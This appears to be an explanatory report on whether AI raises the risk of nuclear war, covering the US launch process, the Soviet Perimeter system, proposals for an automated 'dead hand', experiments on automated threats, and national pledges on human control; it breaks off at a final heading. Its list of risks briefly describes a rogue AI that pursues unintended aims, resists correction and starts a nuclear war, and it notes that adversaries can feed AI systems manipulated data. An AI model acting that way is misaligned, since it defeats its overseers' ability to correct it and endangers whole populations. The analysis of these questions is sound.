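# AI and the Risk of Nuclear War: The Arguments, the Warnings and the Terminator Story

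## How nuclear weapons are commanded and where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernizing their forces and investing in military artificial intelligence. Many analysts think this combination could make nuclear war more likely. Others also see benefits. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Both depend largely on which software is used and where in that chain.

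The system for commanding nuclear weapons is called nuclear command, control and communications, usually shortened to NC3. It covers the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The US version consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), which cites an estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them through 2034. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a figure of $946 billion over ten years for US nuclear forces as a whole. NC3 has to meet two requirements that are in tension. An authorized order must always get through, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

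### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening a response that would do it more harm than the attack could do it good. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, American deterrence rests on the belief that the military would retaliate as soon as the president gave a legal order. The threat works only if some weapons would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate, which is called second-strike capability. Missile submarines provide much of it because they are hard to find at sea. Missiles in silos are easy to find, so a government that relies on them has a reason to consider launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed.

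Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer list several ways it can break down. A government that believes an attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike as its best option, and one that is losing a conventional war may use nuclear weapons to end it.

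They also distinguish three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate when a state means to intensify a conflict, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorized act. Inadvertent escalation, which is harder to guard against, happens when a state does something on purpose without expecting it to cross the other side's threshold. The standard example is a conventional strike that happens to damage an adversary's nuclear forces.

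### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and he or she needs nobody's agreement to do so. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how such an order would come about, drawing partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how many minutes the steps would take if Russia launched a missile attack. These estimates are one analyst's reconstruction, not official figures.

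Planning for nuclear strikes starts long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners turn that guidance into targets and strike options, and lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict. The resulting menu of prepared strikes, called the "black book", stays near the president at all times. Planners revise it constantly, for example by removing a silo if Russia dismantles it.

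About a minute after a missile launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plume. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

By minute four, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must assess how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. The US system compares two independent sources that use different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radar, so that a fault in one sensor is not mistaken for an attack. But the radars detect missiles only in mid-flight, about ten to fifteen minutes after launch.

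If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president into an emergency conference between minutes four and nine. Kehler says more senior people join step by step, although in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably go straight to the president. At around minute nine or ten, the head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options. By Blair's timings, this briefing can happen before radar has confirmed anything. Some advisers may not join the call in time, and the president is free to ignore those who do. Once the discussion turns to strike options, the Pentagon center opens a formal "decision conference".

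Blair estimates that the president would have roughly seven minutes to deliberate on a launch order. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* that some analysts estimate less than ten. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase containing the black book and secure communications equipment. The president can choose a prepared option or ask for a new one, but planners would have time to put together only a small new strike.

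To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons by itself. The Pentagon center then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need to verify the order and unlock the weapons.

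*Execution.* Crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Five two-officer crews jointly control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch. Russian warheads would start landing around minute 27.

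The president may also decide to wait. Submarines would probably survive an attack and bombers can take off early, so a delayed response remains possible. Critics of prompt launch say the time pressure could lead to a war by mistake. Defenders reply that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. This disagreement, which is older than the current interest in AI, is partly about how much a faulty warning would matter.

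A president can also start the process when no attack is under way. The order would go through the same command center but without a deadline, and Kehler expects officers would use the time to ask questions and call in advisers. They must refuse an illegal order. He thinks such a conversation would most likely begin during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. This is relevant to AI because conventional forces are adopting it too.

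Other states differ in ways that are only partly visible from outside. In every known arrangement, the national leader or leaders decide and a human chain of command carries the order, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review. Doctrine varies more. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first. India and Pakistan are so close that either government would have less time to respond to a missile launched by the other than an American president would have in an attack. Russia has Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet-era system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is dead.

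### What "AI" means in this debate

People use the word for at least three kinds of software, and they fail differently.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. For example, the software raises an alert if an object's speed and track meet certain conditions. When it makes a mistake, engineers can in principle trace the steps from input to output to find out why. US early warning already uses semi-automated systems to detect and track launches, and human operators interpret the results.

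Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns drawn from data. During training, the program adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture regularities in its examples. It then applies them to new inputs. In general, nobody can work out the program's rules by inspecting its parameters. The output is also statistical, so a system may find that a signal closely resembles past missile launches, but it cannot explain what caused the signal. A developer can recognize a bad output only by comparing it with a known right answer. This is a problem for nuclear warning because there is no record of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test on.

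Language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text. They answer questions, reason in words and can act as agents, using other software to carry out a series of steps. They absorb biases from the text and sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Armed forces are interested in using them for much more than paperwork. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on one such effort outside the nuclear forces.

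The claim that AI is already in nuclear early warning is true if "AI" includes fixed-rule automation. There is public evidence of work to develop machine learning for early warning, but very little public evidence of any kind about language models in this role.

### Where AI is in use or on offer

The least contentious use of AI is maintenance, where software can predict which parts of a missile or aircraft are about to fail so that technicians can replace them first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists three features of low-risk applications: a single error does little harm, people have time to review the output, and there are clear criteria for judging it. Predictive maintenance does well on all three, whereas early warning does badly on most of them.

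Intelligence analysis is closer to the decision. In September 2026 the Pentagon was inviting companies to propose software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into a single, continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice, new data should appear on screen within five seconds, and ideally two. The software should also provide confidence scores and transparent reasoning, with output for both human operators and automated command-and-control systems. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a response to the confusion of missile defense, and the notice does not describe it as a nuclear system. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect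 nuclear and non-nuclear attacks.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) collects the main proposals for using AI in early warning itself. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several past false alarms, so detecting broken sensors deserves more attention than it gets. Agahi also points out that all three uses are limited because recognizing a launch is a different task from judging whether it is an attack, which depends on the political and military situation.

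Planning is well suited to automation because so much of it is laborious upkeep. AI could work out flight paths for cruise missiles before a conflict, or help revise target lists. It might also help planners build a new strike option faster during a crisis, which Strategic Command has been trying to do by other means for decades.

Decision-support systems go further and propose what to do. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, says in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, that a system might advise that certain targets matter less for the president's political objective, or that other strikes have already destroyed them. He also says that faster detection and analysis could give the president more time to think. It is unclear whether the president would get that time or the rest of the command process would use it up.

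Public sources contain the least information about communications. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communication from command authorities". This suggests Congress thought software might one day help check whether an order is genuine.

Nuclear weapons themselves can also use AI. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. AI can affect nuclear risk from outside the nuclear forces too, through conventional weapons, cyberattacks or the hunt for submarines.

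### What is public and what is secret

The outline of the US launch process is public because former officials have talked about it and Congress has held hearings. The president's guidance on nuclear use is classified, but the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified description. Budgets and calls for proposals show what the military wants to buy, but not necessarily what it has connected to its nuclear systems.

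General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes integration as already under way. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* found in 2025 that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any particular task in nuclear command, and Vaddi calls military integration "a well-kept secret". Confident descriptions of what AI now does inside NC3, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore go beyond the public evidence.

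### Five different claims

When people say that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, they may be making any of these claims:

- A state could let a machine order a launch with no human decision at that moment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says nobody has seriously proposed this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, nonetheless treat it as a live strategic question, asking how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.
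- Humans could keep the decision and get it wrong because a machine misled them. The danger here lies in the assessment and the briefing, well before anyone turns a key.
- AI could speed up conventional war until leaders have too little time to think. This could happen with no AI anywhere in NC3.
- AI could weaken deterrence by working well. If better sensors and analysis exposed submarines, a state might fear losing its second strike, and its adversary might be tempted to attack first.
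- A rogue AI, pursuing aims its operators did not intend and resisting correction, could start a nuclear war itself. This is the Terminator scenario, after the 1984 film.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another, and the risks need different remedies. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, for example, would not protect submarines from detection. The risk that AI could help someone build a nuclear bomb is also separate, because it concerns who has the weapons rather than how a crisis between nuclear-armed states escalates.

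## Whether a state would let a machine launch

Under delegated launch, a machine may order the use of nuclear weapons without a human reviewing the evidence at the time and agreeing that the conditions for launch have been met. Humans still design the system, choose those conditions and switch it on.

Launch on warning is not delegated launch if a president gives the order, even with only minutes to decide. Nor is an arrangement in which junior officers may fire after losing contact with the capital, because they can still refuse. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) use almost the same test, which is whether the system, once someone has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. They add that designers might include an override. That would make the system less dangerous, but it would still be delegated launch if the system launches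 when nobody intervenes.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the closest known case. The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained how it works in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), and later accounts fill in some details:

1. In a crisis, someone in the defense ministry switches the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
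3. If they find any, the system tries to contact the leadership. If it gets through, it shuts itself off.
4. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. The bunker crew can then fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) says there are three officers in that bunker. On this account, Perimeter determines who holds launch authority but leaves people to decide whether to use it, so the launch decision is not delegated to the machine.

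Those people might not be entirely free to choose. Thompson (2009) describes a soldier alone underground, with a checklist in front of him and every sign that the enemy has just destroyed his country. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, who had helped develop the system, what he would do in that position, and Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Sources also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever built a version without the officers. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed one. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets directly if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected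 it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published this account from interview notes in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. It is one participant's recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's statement to Hines months earlier that the system existed. If Surikov was right, Soviet engineers could have built a system for delegated launch in the 1980s, but a military leadership that feared an American first strike rejected it.

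A threat of retaliation deters only an adversary who knows about it, yet Moscow kept Perimeter secret even from its own arms negotiators. Thompson's explanation in the KPBS interview is that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. If radar operators reported an American attack, the leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether to fire before they died. With Perimeter on, they could wait to find out whether the radar had picked up missiles or a flock of geese. Thompson thought that on balance this made the world safer. But his argument depends on the system being designed to wait for actual explosions and to do nothing while the leadership can still be reached.

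Thompson believed in 2009 that Perimeter still existed but was switched off. A former Russian missile commander has since said that it works and has been improved. Media outlets have reported that it now uses AI, but no one has publicly confirmed this.

### The argument for automatic retaliation

The reasoning is older than machine learning. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, sets it out using the "little black box" of Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory. If retaliation is automatic and the enemy knows it, the enemy gains nothing by testing whether the other side has the nerve to respond. For a government that fears a disarming first strike, the full argument needs these premises:

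- An adversary will hold back only if it expects retaliation.
- A fast or hidden attack could kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they give the order. Strategists call this decapitation.
- A machine with instructions prepared in advance could give the order anyway, and would not give it by mistake.
- The adversary would know about the machine and believe that it was switched on.
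- No safer arrangement would do the job.

The best-known American version is Lowther and McGiffin (2019), *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, written by two specialists who had taught nuclear command to the US Air Force. Their main concern is decapitation. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin warn that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and that stealthy cruise missiles might not be seen in time at all. They propose that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes beyond Perimeter, because the software would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming strike.

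They are less committed to the idea than their title suggests, and offer it as one of four options. The United States could also build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or station fast missiles near its adversaries to push them into arms control. They say their main concern is not which option the country chooses. They also concede that a computer could not learn to handle nuclear war by trial and error, the way one learned to master the board game Go.

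Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describe in more detail how the system would work. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during a real attack and leave the decision to the president. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorize the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and the system would refer any disagreement to a human.

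In the automatic mode, the president would choose in advance how to respond to a certain attack, but software would decide whether that attack had come. This is delegated launch, so Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the design avoids giving AI decision-making authority is hard to accept for this mode. The automatic mode would also respond to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions, so it would lack the feature that led Thompson to think Perimeter made accidental war less likely. If the algorithms disagree about an attack that is six minutes away, the safeguard would put the president back in the position the system was supposed to prevent.

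### What the critics answered

Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, was among those who objected that removing humans from the decision could start a war by accident. The most detailed reply came from the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien, who thought the proposal failed even without considering its software. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) examines the new Russian weapons one by one. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they would not know exactly where it would land. The Poseidon drone can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons to get past American missile defenses, which is also the purpose President Putin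 has described.

This is persuasive on glide vehicles and drones. It is only partly reassuring on cruise missiles, because the vulnerability is old but still exists. But cruise missiles pose a different problem for Lowther and McGiffin. They are dangerous because sensors detect them late or not at all, and software cannot respond to a missile that the sensors have missed.

O'Brien's other main objection is that the data may be unreliable. Before a war, an adversary has strong reason to feed false information to the other side's sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy those sensors and the networks that carry their reports. A Go program is given the exact position of every stone, but an automated commander might have to work out whether a silent radar station had been bombed, hacked or unplugged. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better.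 A system designed to ignore such gaps might also ignore a real attack.

He also lists cheaper ways to keep command working: mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. Submarine captains could carry a "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction from the head of government for use if the government no longer exists. This is the strongest reply in the case of the United States, because an adversary planning a decapitation strike would still have to account for the submarines at sea.

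Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented his argument. He still worried about shrinking decision time, and he objected that people expect AI to be perfect when humans under stress make bad decisions too. Layers of safeguards have kept human mistakes from causing a nuclear war, and AI would need the same layers. This is a reasonable point about error rates, but it leaves open what would replace the last safeguard, a person who can refuse to launch. Even some analysts who want more AI in nuclear planning insist on keeping that person. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants models to estimate how China might react to American strikes but rules out letting a computer decide to use nuclear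 weapons.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

Besides retaliating after an attack, the machine could make a threat more convincing before one. A nuclear-armed state may dismiss a threat as a bluff, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Political scientists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

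Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on people in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

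| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with milder wording | Each person read both versions |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference, about 39% in both |
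| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the 2023 study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. The milder 2024 wording dropped the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision.

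The theory is that automation makes a threat more believable, and that a more believable threat makes people back down. Only the first study found both effects. In the second, people believed the threat more but were not significantly more willing to back down. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down, but they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

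Participants may also have responded to a more alarming Putin as much as to the computer. In the automated version he takes an extra, reckless public step, and even a deployment of aircraft can trigger the system. The experiment also has intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on, but convincing an adversary of this may be the hardest part in practice. A leader who can turn the machine on can presumably turn it off again, and an adversary may count on that. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the claim only has to be believable enough to worry the target.

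Drawing on these results, Schwartz and Horowitz warn in their August 2026 article that although Perimeter was a defensive system, Russia could invade a country such as Estonia or Poland and use an automated threat to keep NATO out. They find that such a system might tempt an aggressor, but they do not recommend building one. The 2023 study also found no significant increase in support for military spending, an expected drawback of automation. However, the experiments put people in the position of the target, so they do not show whether a leader would accept the loss of control.

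### Would leaders give up the decision?

Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine, now or in the future. His reasons are strong for the United States and China, but they hold less consistently for a small nuclear state, such as North Korea, that expects an enemy to target its leader first.

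Singer cites the lack of training data from real nuclear wars. This is a serious obstacle to the system Lowther and McGiffin describe, which has to recognize an attack and choose among responses. It matters much less for a crude trigger like Surikov's design, which needed sensors and a few fixed rules but no training. A small state might still find such rules hard to write, because an enemy could try to kill its leader with conventional weapons. Radiation sensors would not detect that attack, so the trigger would have to rely on a loss of communications, which a power failure can also cause.

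*Manipulated inputs.* Singer points out that an adversary could feed a system misleading data, and that developers have found it very hard to protect AI against this. The problem is probably worse for a small state, which has fewer sensors to compare and may face an enemy with far better cyber forces. That enemy could try to stop the system from launching before it attacks, while a third party might try to cause a launch. These risks would give a cautious leader a reason not to build the system, but a leader who expected to be killed in the first hour of a war might build it anyway.

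Singer cites American legislation calling for a human in the loop and the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. Neither binds a third country, and Russia has made no comparable pledge. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, by contrast, provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system, though it does not make clear whether machines or officers would carry it out.

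*Public opinion.* Singer notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and a president who proposed to trust it with nuclear war could expect to lose office. This would restrain a democracy only if the proposal became public, and it would hardly restrain a dictatorship. The Soviet Union built Perimeter without telling its own diplomats.

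Singer gives the most weight to leaders' wish to stay in charge. Politicians tend to trust their own judgment, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to hand over important decisions. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader, can order a nuclear launch. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, although a government might not publish requests for its most sensitive project.

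Leaders want control, which is a good reason to doubt that any of them would let a machine decide while he was alive and able to command. But a dead hand takes over only when the leader is dead or cut off, so he gives up no control he could still use, and it carries out his wishes after his death. Concentrating authority in one person strengthens the motive to build one, because killing that person could paralyze the force. China's chairman system determines who may give the order, but not what happens if he is killed before giving it.

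Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest in passing, without testing it, that leaders without a secure second strike might think automation would help deter a decapitation attack. Such leaders could instead authorize trusted officers to fire if contact is lost. That requires no sensors and leaves someone able to notice a mistake. But it also means giving nuclear weapons to people who might ignore orders or turn against the regime, so a ruler who fears his generals could conclude that a machine is safer.

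## What it means to keep humans in control

Governments have responded to the idea of delegated launch mainly by promising that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this promise, but they have never agreed on what it means. Some versions would allow software to write everything a leader reads before ordering a launch.

### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

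A common definition dates from 2012, when the US Defense Department adopted it for autonomous weapons in general. As the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a specific target until a human operator has selected it and authorized the attack. A human "on the loop" can step in to stop the system, but if that person does nothing, the system chooses and attacks targets on its own.

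Both terms describe a person's place in the process but leave open whether that person has any real basis for the decision. "Meaningful human control" is meant to add that requirement. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, "meaningful" reflects broad agreement that it is not enough for a human simply to approve what an AI system suggests. Presumably the person would also need enough time and independent information to reach a different conclusion, and the power to act on it. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that states have no shared understanding of any of these terms. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, international law does not clearly define the term. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Defense Department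 should make meaningful human control its standard.

Suppose a president decides whether to launch after reading only an AI-written summary of the warning data and intelligence. A human is in the loop, since nothing happens without the president's order. Whether that control is meaningful depends on what the summary leaves out and whether anyone can find out in time. If the summary reported an attack but omitted that radar had not confirmed what the satellites detected, the president would be free to choose but would have a false picture of the situation. An adviser would need to have read the original reports to correct it.

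A president might also choose from a list of options drawn up by AI. A human would still select and authorize the action, but the AI may have left out options such as waiting or a smaller strike. Presidents already choose from a list prepared for them, but people wrote and checked it in advance, and someone on the call can explain why an option is missing. An AI-made list could meet the same standard if people reviewed it in the same way, which is much easier in peacetime than during an attack.

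The hardest case is an officer with two minutes to overrule an alert. This is close to real conditions, since on Blair's timeline the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report. The officer is in the loop if the alert goes no further until they confirm it, but only on the loop if it goes forward unless they cancel it, even though the screen and the time limit may be the same in both cases. If an uncancelled alert led straight to a launch, this would be delegated launch with an override. More plausibly, it would lead to an emergency call to the president, who would be in the loop for the launch but responding to an alarm that no human had endorsed. Two minutes might be enough for an officer who has a second source to check. Without one, the officer can only guess whether the machine is right, and people under pressure tend to assume that it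 is.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that the legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, while decision-support software raises equally urgent problems even though it formally leaves the decision to a person. They propose "extended" meaningful human control to cover such software. They give the example of nuclear early warning, where lack of time, the limits of human attention and the opacity of the software together leave the person with little real influence over the decision.

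### What governments have promised

The main American commitments, and the one American agreement with China specifically about nuclear weapons, use noticeably different words.

| Text | Date | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration, which a later one can change |
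| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI bill | April 2023 | No federal money for an autonomous system to launch nuclear weapons, or to select targets for them, without "meaningful human control" | None, because Congress did not pass it |
| Biden-Xi statement | November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, not binding |
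| Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | December 2024 | The use of AI should leave intact the rule of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Part of a statute, but only as a statement of policy |

The 2022 review has the widest scope because it includes actions that inform the president. Read strictly, it would require a human to take part in preparing the AI summary and the list of options. But the government decides which actions are "critical", and a human somewhere in the process may not catch an error. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision, and section 1638 singles out the steps that carry it out. A president who read only an AI summary and then gave the order would comply with both.

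The Trump administration kept the wider version of the promise. In its May 2026 report to the Review Conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), it said it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. But it dropped the phrase "all actions critical to," so it is less clear how far down the chain the promise applies.

American law has changed less. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey lists no statute on the subject after section 1638. Guerra (2025) wants Congress to write the human-in-the-loop requirement into law and ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons systems. Guerra calls such a law essential but insufficient, and would add investment in AI safety research and confidence-building measures with China.

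Besides the United States and China, the association credits five other nuclear-armed states with a commitment or similar statement:

- **United Kingdom.** Its June 2022 defense AI strategy promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it makes of AI.
- **France.** In August 2022 it joined Britain and the United States in a working paper for that year's NPT conference. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use.
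- **Russia.** In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, it said that people's involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, with the country's leaders exercising strict oversight.
- **India.** In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".
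- **Pakistan.** It supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

Israel and North Korea are the two without a pledge.

Including Russia in the count of seven is generous, because its statement describes how it runs its forces now and makes no promise about software. This may be why some analysts say Russia has made no pledge comparable to the American and Chinese one. In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated its general position that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that, as of November 2026, governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed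 to renouncing one.

Even these loose statements were hard to get. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts two failures in 2023. In February the United States included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft political declaration on military AI, but by November it had removed the clause. Bonnie Jenkins, the US official responsible for arms control, said other governments thought the subject needed much more discussion, and Washington did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block". Also in November, Biden's aides hoped for an agreement with Xi on AI in nuclear command but did not even get a formal set of talks. Lawfare suggests that China may have seen little value in the offer because the United States had already made the promise on its own and so was giving nothing up. People also tend to discount a proposal because a rival has made it. A year later, Xi agreed to the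 one sentence in the table.

### The UN resolution

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), asks for more than any of these pledges. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also tell relevant forums how they put this into effect, voluntarily and without harming national security. The preamble also warns of risks beyond the launch decision: distorted decision-making, shorter response times and AI outputs that are flawed or invented.

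The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on November 6, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on December 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-armed state that did not oppose the resolution abstained, which means China, India and Pakistan abstained.

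Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution even though they had largely met its central request. The clearest American explanation concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States supported in 2024 but opposed in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Washington probably had the same worry about the nuclear resolution. Russia most likely objected because it dislikes undefined terms, and this resolution does not define "human control and oversight" either. The preamble also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence rarely like to endorse. The Observer Research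 Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the vote as reflecting a wider divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

### What 2026 added

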